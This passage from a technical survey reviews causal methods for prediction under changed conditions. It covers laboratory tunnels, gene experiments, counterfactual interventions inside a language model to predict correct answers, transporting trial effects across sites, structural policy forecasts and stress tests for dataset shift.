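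The clearest improvement comes from using causal models to generate training data. Helli and colleagues pre-trained a tabular foundation model on artificial tables from structural causal models whose links change strength over time. A second causal model controls these changes, so several links can drift together. Given a real table with dates, the network can detect drift and extrapolate it. On 18 datasets, ten of them real, its accuracy in later periods was 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the strongest competing methods, and its AUROC was 0.832, compared with 0.786. The competing methods included tree-based models, the same foundation model without drifting links, and methods from Wild-Time. The network uses every input, whether or not it causes the outcome, and is trained to handle changes in the relations between them.

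## Experiments in which the true causes are known

Nastl and Hardt sorted their inputs into causes and non-causes by judgement, so wrong labels might explain why the causal predictors did poorly. That explanation is much less plausible when researchers can change each variable themselves and see what responds. They can do this in a purpose-built machine, in living cells by suppressing one gene at a time, and in a neural network, where they can read and overwrite any internal value.

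### A light tunnel and a wind tunnel

In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) describe two computer-controlled boxes they built to test algorithms. The light tunnel has a lamp at one end, two rotating polarising filters, and light sensors before, between and after the filters. The wind tunnel has two fans, a hatch and several barometers. A computer can set 32 of the light tunnel's 41 variables, including sensor settings such as exposure time. Each arrow in the published causal graphs means that setting one variable changes later readings of another. Gamella and colleagues checked the arrows with randomised experiments, but a missing arrow means only that they know of no effect.

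In one test, Gamella and colleagues predicted the infrared reading of the first sensor, which depends on the lamp's red, green and blue settings. They fitted linear regressions with different inputs to 100 observations, then changed the lamp's brightness, the angle of a filter, or the exposure time used for one of the other readings. The error of the regression on the lamp settings alone varied least across these changes. Adding other sensors' readings lowered the error in the original conditions but raised it wherever a change affected those readings.

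The real hardware shows the same trade-off as the toxin example. But a steady error doesn't make a model useful, since always guessing the average reading from the training data also gave a steady error unless the lamp changed. Gamella and colleagues also didn't test a new exposure time for the infrared reading that the causal predictor had to predict, which would probably have made it less accurate.

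In two other tests, the inputs were effects of the outcome. One neural network estimated the lamp's colour from photographs, and another estimated the position of the wind tunnel's hatch from the air pressure response to a short burst from a fan. Both did worse under altered conditions. Changing the number of readings the barometer took per measurement was enough to make the hatch network fail, although it barely altered the pressure curves. A causal predictor would not have helped, because the experimenters set the hatch and nothing measured in the tunnel causes its position. A model that diagnoses a disease from its effects on a scan is in the same situation.

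In the light-tunnel test described earlier, Kostin and colleagues used the same infrared reading as the outcome, and invariant causal prediction did better than anchor regression and ordinary training. The choice of environments may explain this result. The training environments differed in the angle of a filter and in the exposure time of the second sensor's infrared reading, while the new environment had a different exposure time for the first sensor's visible-light reading. Nothing in training had disturbed that visible-light reading, so the training data gave no basis for ordinary training or anchor regression to reduce its weight. Invariant causal prediction can drop such an input, as it dropped the symptom score when only average exposure changed.

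A developer without a causal graph would have to infer one, which proved difficult even in the tunnels. Two standard algorithms found the strong, linear effects of the lamp but did poorly on the non-linear effects of the filters and the weak effects of some small extra lights. A third algorithm did about as well as random guessing on wind-tunnel data, although the data were of the kind it was designed for. Newer methods may do better. *CDFM* (2026) presents a model trained entirely on simulated systems to infer causal graphs, and reports strong performance on the light-tunnel tasks.

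### Changes chosen by an opponent

Outside the laboratory, people may change a model's inputs on purpose. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, give the example of an insurer that predicts claims from a car's safety features and its colour. A driver can lower the predicted risk by adding safety features or by picking a different colour, but only the safety features also lower the real risk.

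Kühne and colleagues ran such a contest in the light tunnel. The outcome was a yes-or-no variable derived from the first sensor's infrared reading. An opponent could alter the third sensor's readings and chose whichever of up to 49 altered environments gave the lowest average prediction. The opponent strongly influenced only the model that used every input, which also had the highest error when large alterations were allowed.

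The model that used only the lamp settings was hard to manipulate but not the most accurate. A model that also used the second sensor had the lowest error except when the opponent's choice was very limited, even though the second sensor's readings don't cause the first's. Kühne and colleagues suspect a hidden confounder such as background light. According to the graph they drew from the published information, the sensors' readings should be independent of one another given the lamp settings. Statistical tests rejected this in most training environments, so the graph was probably incomplete, even though the machine was built to have known causes.

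A simplified version shows why the second sensor helps. Let H be the background light, and let H and the noise terms each have mean 0 and variance 1:

- reading 1 (the outcome) = lamp + H + N₁
- reading 2 = lamp + H + N₂
- reading 3 = lamp + H + N₃ + d, where d is the opponent's change

| Inputs to the predictor | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Lamp | 2 |
| Lamp, reading 2 | 1.5 |
| Lamp, readings 2 and 3 | 1.33 + d²/9 |

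Reading 2 contains information about H that the opponent can't corrupt. Of the three predictors, the one that uses all the inputs is best until d reaches about 1.2, and the one that uses the lamp and reading 2 is best after that, so the causal predictor is never the best.

Kühne and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a set of inputs called the stable blanket. With no hidden variables, this is the set left by the earlier rule for selection diagrams, minus any inputs that add nothing to the prediction. A predictor that uses the stable blanket does at least as well as one that uses only the causes, whether the opponent tries to maximise the error or to push the prediction in one direction, with a penalty for doing so.

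The right inputs can also be found without a graph. Kühne and colleagues used a method that tests which sets of inputs have a stable relation to the outcome and then averages the models that also predict well. With data from three environments, it chose the lamp settings and the second sensor, the set they expected if there was a hidden confounder. In their simulations, however, the opponent could also increase a model's error by moving the inputs to values where the model's estimate of the relation was poor. More training data reduced this problem for the stable models but not for the model that used every input.

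### Genes switched down one at a time

Biologists can suppress a single gene and measure how the activity of other genes changes. They know which gene they suppressed, but not all the routes by which the effects spread. In the yeast study described earlier, invariant causal prediction yielded few predictions about which gene affects which, but most of them were confirmed.

In their test on human cells, Kostin and colleagues instead predicted one gene's activity from the activity of nine others. They trained on unaltered cells and on cells with one of three randomly chosen genes suppressed, then tested on cells with the gene suppressed that shifted the data most. Invariant causal prediction accepted no set of inputs, so it could only predict a constant. Kostin and colleagues suspect that non-linear effects, as well as hidden confounding, caused this. They had ruled out a direct change to the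 outcome by excluding cells in which the outcome gene itself was suppressed.

Models with many more genes and far more data have also struggled. In 2025, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested how well several deep-learning models, some pre-trained on data from millions of cells, predicted gene activity after changes they had not seen. None of the models consistently did better than simple baselines. One baseline predicted the effect of changing a pair of genes by adding the effects of changing each gene alone, which assumes the genes don't interact. The deep models were not causal predictors, so the result doesn't count against methods that look for stable relations. It does show that a model can be trained on many interventions without learning to predict how their effects combine.

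### Inside a language model

A neural network is easier to experiment on than a cell, because researchers can rerun it with one internal value replaced and everything else the same. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used this technique to predict whether a language model's answers would be right. The experiments were mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model released in 2024.

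One task asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier research had found that a language model solves it by making two comparisons, one with each limit. To find where the model stores the result of a comparison, researchers run it on two prompts, a base and a source, and copy part of its internal state from the source run into the base run:

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) · r_base + QᵀQ · r_source

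Here r is a list of internal values, and Q picks out the directions thought to hold the result. The first term keeps the rest of the base prompt's state, and the second inserts the result from the source prompt. If the answer changes as the two-comparison procedure implies, the directions Q picks out are a cause of the answer. An algorithm adjusts Q to make this happen as often as possible.

Huang and colleagues' main method, counterfactual simulation, applies this to a new prompt whose correct answer is unknown:

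1. Run the model on the new prompt and record the causal value V.
2. Insert V into runs on several other prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Score the new answer by how reliably these runs give the answer that the procedure implies for V.

If B stands for everything else in the internal state, the score estimates

P(answer | V) = average over B of P(answer | V, B)

A high score means V determines the answer regardless of what surrounds it, which suggests the model is solving the new prompt in its usual way. A low score suggests the answer came from something else and is less trustworthy. The method needs no examples of wrong answers, but it must run the model several times for each prompt.

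Huang and colleagues compared it with two approaches that ignore causes. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. The other trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. They tested each approach on five tasks, first with familiar prompts and then with changes that should not affect the right answer, such as replacing a dollar sign with a lira sign. Half of the answers in each test were wrong, and the table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones. The confidence column shows the best of four variants in each row.

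| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at end of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, familiar prompts | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Price range, lira sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Which person a sentence refers to, familiar prompts | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Which person, names in another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Factual recall, familiar prompts | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.924 |
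| Factual recall, new worked examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam, familiar prompts | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

In the price task, the probe did better than counterfactual simulation on familiar prompts. With the lira sign, the probe's score fell by almost a third of a point to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation's fell by only 0.05. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings, and Huang and colleagues report that it improved on earlier methods by an average of 13.84%.

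Counterfactual simulation has two advantages in this comparison, because it uses causal features and also intervenes on them. Huang and colleagues' probe results separate the two. Across the ten unfamiliar settings, probes averaged 0.68 when trained on the background part of the internal state, 0.71 when trained on the end of the prompt, and 0.78 when trained on the causal features. Choosing causal features therefore helps even without intervening. But with the lira sign, the probe on causal features scored only 0.693, so most of the advantage there came from the interventions.

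Some values early in the network's computation strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly, so a feature that causes the answer is not necessarily useful. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these values easily whether or not it answers correctly. The method also requires someone to know roughly how the model solves the task. Counterfactual simulation gained little or nothing on the multiple-choice exam, where questions range from abstract algebra to international law and share little except their format.

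### How far the laboratory resembles the field

Causal knowledge was most useful where researchers understood the mechanism as well as the intervention. It gave stable predictions in the light tunnel and reliable warnings about the language model's errors, but invariant causal prediction found nothing usable in the human gene data. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, gains were also clearer on tasks whose solution procedure is well understood than on the exam. In the light tunnel, though, causal knowledge was best used to decide which non-causes to keep as predictors, and a model restricted to causes was stable but less accurate.

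Most of these experiments also kept the outcome's own mechanism fixed, although the photograph test included a change in the lamp colours that the network had to predict. In the infrared test, Gamella and colleagues did not change the exposure time of the predicted reading. Kühne and colleagues did not let the opponent intervene on the outcome, and Kostin and colleagues discarded the cells in which the outcome gene was suppressed. Huang and colleagues changed only details that do not affect the right answer. These choices are sensible for testing whether a method works when its assumptions hold, but nobody can keep the outcome's mechanism fixed in the field. For example, payment rules changed how often hospitals recorded sepsis, and heart disease in England declined among people with the same recorded risk factors.

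The sensor changes are the most realistic, since a technician might change an exposure time or barometer setting without telling the model's developers. Using a different currency sign resembles a software change that reformats a model's inputs. But the researchers usually changed one known thing at a time, whereas patients, treatments and software all changed at once for the arthritis model in San Francisco.

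Failures in such simple systems are therefore more informative than successes. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) uses the light tunnel to test methods that try to recover causal variables from raw data. It argues that a method that fails there will probably fail in more complex settings, but that a method that succeeds there may still fail elsewhere.

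Kühne and colleagues describe a similar contest with an opponent in American credit scoring. Credit scores count cards that an applicant may use without being liable for the debt. For a fee, companies would add an applicant to a stranger's well-kept account, which improved the applicant's credit record but did not make them more likely to repay. Adding one such account was estimated to lift 28% of subprime borrowers into a better credit category. In 2007 the score developer FICO announced that its next model would ignore all accounts for which the applicant was not liable. After warnings that this might break a rule requiring lenders to consider accounts shared with a spouse, FICO gave them less weight instead. Ignoring them would have left overall accuracy about the same but made predictions significantly worse for people with two or fewer accounts of their own.

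## Causal estimates carried to new sites and new policies

A government deciding whether to pay for job counselling needs to know how many more people would find work because of it, not just who is likely to find work. A randomised trial can estimate this effect for the people who take part, even if there are hidden confounders, because chance alone decides who gets the counselling. But the government usually wants to act in other towns or run a different programme from the one in the trial, and randomisation within the trial doesn't guarantee that the estimate will hold in either case.

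### Reweighting an effect for a new population

Suppose a trial in one city finds that counselling raises employment by 10 percentage points among people under 40 and by 2 points among older people. Half the participants are under 40, so the average effect is 6 points. In a second city, only a quarter of job seekers are under 40. If the effect at each age is the same there, the average effect is

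¼ · 10 + ¾ · 2 = 4 points

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, write this calculation as a transport formula:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

Here x is the treatment, z is the age group, and the asterisk marks the new population. The age-specific results come from the trial and the weights come from ordinary records in the second city, so nobody has to run a second experiment.

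Demographers have used the same arithmetic for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim add a rule for when it is correct. The rule uses the selection diagrams described earlier, in which a node S points to every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. The formula is valid if z consists of pre-treatment characteristics and S gives no further information about the outcome once we know z and an experimenter has set the treatment. The trial must also have included people from every age group in the second city.

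In the example, S can point to age without invalidating the formula. It can also point to the treatment, because randomisation removes whatever normally leads people to seek counselling. The formula does not allow S to point to employment. If the second city is in a recession, counselling could help less there at every age, and the formula would miss this. Pearl and Bareinboim call their rule a worst-case analysis because it allows for any variable to alter the effect. If the recession lowered employment by the same amount with and without counselling, the 4-point estimate would still be right.

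The choice of z matters as much as the diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim consider researchers who have no record of age and instead use language proficiency, which is correlated with age but doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose that in the trial city 20% of younger people and 80% of older people speak the local language fluently. The effect is then 3.6 points among fluent speakers and 8.4 among the rest, only because fluent speakers tend to be older. In the second city, 65% of people are fluent instead of 50%, and there are two possible explanations for this difference.

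| Why more people are fluent | True effect | Trial result, unadjusted | Trial result, reweighted by fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages are the same, but younger people learn the language sooner | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Three-quarters of people are 40 or over | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |

Reweighting by fluency gives the wrong answer in both cases, and records of fluency can't show which case applies.

The weights must change if the treatment affects z, as when z is cholesterol in a trial of a heart drug. The analyst then needs the distribution of cholesterol among people in the new population given the drug, P*(z | do(x)), instead of P*(z). For some diagrams no formula works. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) provides a procedure that returns a correct formula whenever one exists. But the procedure requires a finished diagram, so someone must already know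 which mechanisms differ.

### How much the recorded characteristics explain

Multi-site trials can test reweighting because each site has its own randomised estimate. In *Is it who you are or where you are?*, Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2021) reanalysed three American welfare-to-work experiments from 1988 to 1994, with 69,399 participants at 59 sites. Each site randomly chose who could attend a job-training programme. The outcome was having any earnings two years later. Lu and colleagues reweighted the participants at each site to resemble the whole group on 23 characteristics, such as past earnings, number of children and high-school completion. If the sites had differed only in these characteristics, the programme's effects at each site would have become nearly equal.

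Reweighting barely reduced the variation in effects across sites. After allowing for sampling error, the standard deviation was 6.0 percentage points before reweighting and 5.7 after. The characteristics used for reweighting therefore explained just under 10% of the variance, since 1 − (5.7/6.0)² is about 0.1. This estimate is imprecise because reweighting reduced the effective number of participants at the median site from 729 to 181. The 95% confidence interval for the 5.7 runs from 3.6 to 8.3, so the true share could be well above 10%, or zero. The remaining differences could come from local job markets, how each site ran its programme, or unrecorded characteristics.

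Reweighting did change one conclusion. Before reweighting, Florida's Project Independence looked like the least effective of the three experiments. Afterward, the National Evaluation of Welfare-to-Work Strategies did, although the estimate for Florida had become very uncertain because its participants were so unlike those in the other experiments.

Effects varied even more in French trials of public and private counselling for job seekers. *Estimating treatment-effect heterogeneity across sites* (2024) reports an average gain in employment of about 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation across sites of 8 to 9 points. If the effects were normally distributed, counselling would have lowered employment at about two sites in five, so a town that expected the average gain could easily be wrong about the sign. Take-up also differed between sites, but not by enough to explain all the variation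 in effects.

Extending a policy to everyone can also change the conditions it depends on. In the late 1980s, schools in Tennessee randomly assigned young pupils to classes of 13 to 17 or 22 to 25, and the pupils in small classes got higher test scores. From 1996, California paid its schools to cut classes in the same grades from about 30 pupils to 20. Schools across the state needed more teachers at the same time, and many of those they hired had little experience or lacked full credentials. California's evaluators could not determine how much of a later rise in scores came from the smaller classes. Reweighting Tennessee's results to match California's pupils would not have revealed the teacher shortage, because the policy itself caused it.

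### Predicting the size of the unexplained part

If recorded characteristics explain so little, an analyst needs another way to judge how far an effect may differ at a new site. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) looked for one using 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites, drawn from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. The leader of one project invited laboratories where theory suggested that the original findings would hold, while laboratories volunteered for the other.

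For each hypothesis and each pair of sites, Jin and colleagues took the full data from one site but only the participants' characteristics from the other, such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. They calculated a 95% prediction interval for the second site's estimate and checked whether the estimate fell inside it. Intervals that ignored differences between sites contained the estimate too rarely. Intervals adjusted for the recorded characteristics by either of two standard methods also missed it too often, and for some hypotheses they did worse than the unadjusted ones. The adjustment did not reliably bring the first site's estimate closer to the second's, and the adjusted intervals understated the remaining uncertainty.

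Jin and colleagues then compared the sizes of the covariate shift and the conditional shift. They start from a quantity φ whose average over participants is the effect:

φ = T·Y/π − (1 − T)·Y/(1 − π)

T is 1 for treated people and 0 for the rest, and π is the probability of treatment. Let φ_P(X) be the average of φ at the old site P among people with characteristics X. The effect at the new site Q then exceeds the effect at P by

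- E_Q[φ_P(X)] − E_P[φ_P(X)], *different people*
- plus E_Q[φ − φ_P(X)], *different effects among similar people*

In these raw units, the contribution of different people depends on how strongly the effect varies with their characteristics. If the effect is the same at every age, even a large difference in age contributes nothing. Jin and colleagues therefore standardise both shifts:

- conditional shift = |E_Q[φ − φ_P(X)]| / sd_P(φ − φ_P(X))
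- covariate shift = √( average over characteristics of [(E_Q[X] − E_P[X]) / sd_P(X)]² )

Jin and colleagues' measure of covariate shift does not involve the effect. They could have divided the contribution from having different people by the standard deviation of φ_P(X), but in social science that standard deviation is often close to zero, which makes the ratio unstable.

On these scales, the conditional shift was usually smaller than the covariate shift, and the two tended to rise together, for example when one laboratory was in the United States and the other abroad. An analyst who knows only the characteristics at a new site can therefore use the covariate shift as a limit on the conditional shift. Suppose average age differs by 0.14 standard deviations and the share of women by 0.02. The covariate shift is √((0.14² + 0.02²)/2) = 0.1. If φ − φ_P(X) has a standard deviation of 40 points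 on some attitude scale, the interval extends 0.1 × 40 = 4 points to either side of the reweighted estimate.

These intervals contained the new estimate at least 95% of the time for most hypotheses, and they were much narrower than intervals that assumed the worst possible shift. When data from other experiments at the same sites were available, Jin and colleagues could use those data to set the limit instead, and coverage was again close to 95%.

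The result is compatible with the large conditional shifts that Liu and colleagues found in census and traffic data, because even large shifts in recorded characteristics explain little of the change in an effect that hardly depends on them.

Jin and colleagues propose that the pattern arises because many small, unrelated accidents make each kind of person slightly more or less common at the new site. Such accidents disturb recorded and unrecorded characteristics about equally. The standardised conditional shift tends to be smaller because part of the spread in φ comes from the random assignment of treatment, which works the same way at every site.

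They restrict the claim to settings like these, in which laboratories follow one protocol and deviate from it only by accident. Their counterexample is a study of university students followed by one that recruits only middle-aged people. The claim seems even less suited to policy changes, because those are deliberate. The payment rules for sepsis, for instance, could change how hospitals coded patients without changing any patient's age or income. The covariate shift would then be close to zero, and so would the limit, even though the recorded outcome had changed substantially.

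### Testing whether a model of effects generalises

An analyst may also want to know whether a particular model can carry effects between two environments. de Vassimon Manela, Yang and Evans (2024), in *Testing Generalizability in Causal Inference*, point out that an error score doesn't settle this, since nobody can say whether a mean squared error of 5 means that a model has failed. They propose a test with a known right answer:

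1. Use data from the new environment to estimate how the outcome depends on treatment and characteristics, in a form that gives the average effect exactly.
2. Generate artificial outcomes from this relation for the people in the old environment.
3. Train the model on these outcomes and use it to estimate the average effect in the new environment.
4. Repeat this many times, and use a t-test to check whether the estimates centre on the known effect.

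Because the artificial outcomes follow the same relation in both environments, the test can detect a model that fails because the population or the selection of people for treatment differs, but not one that fails because the effect itself has changed. In the welfare-to-work and psychology experiments, differences between people accounted for little of the variation between sites, so a model could pass this test and still be wrong at most sites.

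Testing only the average also hides errors that cancel. In the second city, a model that gave everyone an effect of 4 points would pass, although the true effects are 10 and 2. Conversely, with enough repetitions, a t-test will reject a model whose bias is too small to matter, so the analyst should look at the size of the bias as well as the p-value.

### Forecasting the effect of an untried policy

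The transport formula reweights an effect that has already been estimated, so it cannot be used for a policy that nobody has tried. For such policies, economists use structural models, which describe what people want and what each option costs them. Economists can then represent a new policy as a new option or a changed price. These models have forecast best when the policy changed something that people already faced in varying amounts.

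The economist Daniel McFadden tested one on BART, a rail system that was under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area in the early 1970s. His team surveyed people in 1972 and 1973, then interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running. In models of this kind, each way of getting to work has a value V, which depends on things such as its cost and duration. In the simplest version, the chance that a commuter chooses option i is

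P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

People's choices between cars and buses show how much they mind an extra minute or an extra dollar. A researcher can use this, along with a new railway's expected fares and travel times, to estimate the railway's value to travellers before anyone has used it. McFadden reported the results in the transport magazine ACCESS (2002).

| Journey to work | Predicted share | Actual share | Error (points) |
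|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

The official forecast of BART's share was about 15%. McFadden's forecast was almost exact, which must be partly luck, since the same model missed the other shares by one to four points. Even a four-point error would have left it closer than the official forecast. But McFadden describes the official forecast as a loose calculation with some boosterism added, so the comparison doesn't show how well a careful forecast without a structural model would have done.

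A programme in Mexico allowed a stricter test, against a randomised trial. In 1997 the government began PROGRESA, which paid poor rural families if their children attended school regularly. To evaluate it, the government randomly assigned 320 of 506 villages to receive the payments and the other 186 to receive none. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, modelled how parents decide about births, schooling and child labour, and fitted the model only to families who were receiving no payments at the time.

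These families paid no school fees, so the data contained no direct evidence of how they would respond to a change in the price of schooling. But a child who goes to school gives up a wage, and wages varied with the child's age and sex and the village's distance from a city. In the model, a payment for attending school works much like a cut in the wage the child gives up.

The model predicted that attendance would rise by 10.1 percentage points for girls aged 12 to 15 in the villages due to receive payments. The trial's estimate was between 7.9 and 10.3 points, depending on how Todd and Wolpin calculated it. For boys, the model predicted a similar rise, but the trial's estimates were smaller and usually not statistically significant. Comparing only attendance rates under the programme would have missed this failure, because the predicted rate was within one point of the actual rate for both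 boys and girls.

The model did worst for children who had finished sixth grade but were behind for their age. It overestimated their attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys, although the trial's estimates for these small groups are imprecise. The error matters because the programme paid most for the grades these children would enter next.

Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, challenge the assumption that a payment affects enrolment as much as an equal cut in children's wages. They fitted a different model to data that included families receiving payments, so they could estimate the effects of payments and wages separately. They found that a grant raised enrolment much more than an equal cut in wages did. A model fitted only to wage variation should therefore predict too small an effect, yet Todd and Wolpin's prediction was about right for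 girls and too large for boys. One possible explanation is that Todd and Wolpin's model contained errors that partly cancelled for this policy but may not cancel for another.

That possibility weakens the forecasts Todd and Wolpin most wanted to make, for policies no trial had tested. The model predicts that children would complete about half a year more of schooling if the programme had existed since their parents married. Paying more, but only for sixth grade and above, would make the gain about a quarter larger at the same cost. Giving families 5,000 pesos a year without requiring school attendance would produce about a fifth of the original gain at roughly ten times the cost. The trial supports these figures only indirectly, through the model's success with one schedule of payments.

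Todd and Wolpin also describe two earlier studies that compared a structural model with a simpler one. Only the first involved a change of policy. In 1982 an American firm offered workers over 55 a bonus to retire, and a structural model fitted to earlier years forecast the departures better than a standard regression. The second study forecast the occupations of young American men as they grew older. The structural model did better for white-collar jobs and the simpler model for blue-collar jobs.

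### Whether forward-looking models survive a change in monetary policy

The Lucas critique implies that models of the whole economy should be more stable if they describe how people form expectations. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, tested this on American data from 1966 to 1997. The two kinds of model they compared explain inflation, π, in different ways:

- backward-looking: πₜ = b₀ + b₁πₜ₋₁ + b₂πₜ₋₂ + b₃πₜ₋₃ + b₄πₜ₋₄ + b₅yₜ₋₁ + error
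- forward-looking: πₜ = b₀ + Eₜ[πₜ₊₁] + b₁yₜ + error

Here t counts quarters, y is the gap between actual and potential output, and Eₜ[πₜ₊₁] is the inflation people expect for the next quarter. Each model has a similar equation for output. Economists derived the forward-looking equations from the decisions of firms and consumers.

The Federal Reserve changed its operating procedures in October 1979, soon after Paul Volcker became chairman. Estrella and Fuhrer tested whether each model's coefficients changed after that date. The first three columns of figures give p-values, so low values are evidence of a change. The last column gives the correlation between actual inflation after 1979 and the predictions of a model fitted to earlier data.

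| Model | Change by 1979–82 | Change by 1979–87 | Change by 1979–97 | Correlation with inflation after 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Forward-looking | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | −0.90 |
| Forward-looking, with errors that persist between quarters | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.0015 | 0.64 |

The simpler model did better on every measure. The forward-looking models fit so poorly that a change in their coefficients should have been hard to detect, but the tests still detected one.

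Several details make the result less decisive. In the basic forward-looking model, only the constants changed, b₀ and its counterpart for output. The p-value of 0.0015 rose to 0.11 when Estrella and Fuhrer allowed for the small sample. Their test that searched for the date of the break instead of assuming one also found a change in the backward-looking model's coefficients, with a p-value of 0.019. When they included the Federal Reserve's own behaviour in this test, none of the models was stable.

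The change in policy may also have been too mild to test the critique properly. Estrella and Fuhrer estimated a rule for how the Federal Reserve sets interest rates, and found evidence in only one of two tests that the rule changed in 1979. The backward-looking model might have survived because people do base their expectations on past inflation, or because policy changed too little to alter those expectations. If the second explanation is right, a larger change could still break the model. Estrella and Fuhrer conclude that the critique is a reason to test every model for stability, including those designed to escape it.

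McFadden, and Todd and Wolpin, could observe thousands of people who faced different travel times or wages, and learn from their choices how people respond to a change. Monetary models are estimated from a single economy, and these data don't record what people expected. The basic forward-looking model was already failing under the old policy, when its predictions had a correlation of −0.75 with inflation. A theory of behaviour can make a forecast more stable only if the theory is roughly right, and the data from before 1979 were enough to cast doubt on this one.

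## Stress tests that simulate a change

Trials and policy forecasts take years, and a developer usually has to decide whether to trust a predictor before conditions change. The developer can instead simulate the change on existing data. Held-out scores can't replace this test, because models with equal scores may work in different ways. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, determine which of these models the developer gets.

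Even a model with the right causal equations can be underspecified. In the simplest model of an epidemic, infected people infect others at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.1 a day both when β = 0.2 and D = 10 and when β = 0.6 and D = 2, but the first epidemic peaks with 15% of the population infected at once and the second with 1.5%. D'Amour and colleagues simulated such an epidemic and found fits that matched the early data equally well but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

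They found the same problem in large neural networks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test images, average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of those images, average accuracy was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary images did not help predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. In another experiment, the performance of ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test set.

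Their genetic example bears directly on causal predictors because people tend to inherit certain genetic variants together, which makes a variant that affects a trait hard to distinguish from its neighbours. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure, each with a different choice of variants from the same clusters. The predictors did about equally well on held-out British participants in UK Biobank, but their performance varied far more on other participants. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135, so researchers could not tell from the British data alone which choice of variants would transfer.

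Passing one stress test is also weak evidence that a model will pass another. D'Amour and colleagues ran 100 language models through a dozen tests that introduced changes such as spelling errors and added negations, and scores on most pairs of tests had little correlation. Developers therefore have to choose tests that resemble the change they expect and repeat them whenever they retrain the model.

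### Searching for the most harmful change

Often a tester knows which mechanism may change but not how. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let an algorithm look for the worst case. The tester names the variables Z whose distribution must stay the same and the variables W whose dependence on Z may change. All other variables keep their relation to W and Z. The tester also chooses a proportion q of the records to keep. The worst-case risk is then

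max over h of (1/q) · E[h(W,Z) · R(W,Z)], where E[h(W,Z) | Z] = q for every value of Z

R(W,Z) is the model's average loss on records with given values of W and Z, and h(W,Z) is the share of those records to keep. In effect, the algorithm keeps the records on which the model does worst, but it must keep the same share at every value of Z. A smaller q allows a larger shift.

*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives a small example in which a model diagnoses a disease from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test and, if so, the result. Half the patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. The model has learned to treat the absence of a test as a sign of health, so it classifies every untested patient as healthy. With the paper's settings, among tested patients it correctly classifies 93%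 of the sick and 31% of the healthy. Its overall accuracy is 75%.

Let Z be the disease, W the decision to test, and q one half. From the sick patients, the algorithm keeps all the untested ones, since the model is always wrong about them, and adds tested ones until it has half of the sick. From the healthy patients, it keeps all the tested ones and adds untested ones until it has half of the healthy. In the resulting sample, doctors test 46% of the sick and 54% of the healthy, and the model's accuracy is 53%. Once q falls below 27%, the sample contains only untested sick patients and tested healthy ones.

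No hospital would test only its healthy patients. Thams and colleagues object that q gives the tester too little control over what kind of change the algorithm finds, and they describe the change with explicit parameters instead:

P_δ(test | Y) = σ(η(Y) + δ₀ + δ₁ · Y)

Here Y is 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones, η(Y) is the current log-odds of being tested, and σ turns log-odds into a probability. δ₀ changes testing for everyone, and δ₁ is an additional change for the sick. To estimate the loss after such a change, the analyst gives each old record the weight P_δ(W | Y) / P(W | Y), where W records whether that patient was tested. The analyst can set limits on δ₀ and δ₁, find the worst case within them, and tighten them if that case is implausible.

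| Permitted change | Worst case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy get a test | 75% |
| Any change | All the healthy and none of the sick get a test | 16% |
| Any overall change, with a limit on δ₁ | Nobody gets a test | 50% |
| The same δ₀ for everyone, with testing at most 20 points lower | 49% of the sick and 11% of the healthy get a test | 69% |

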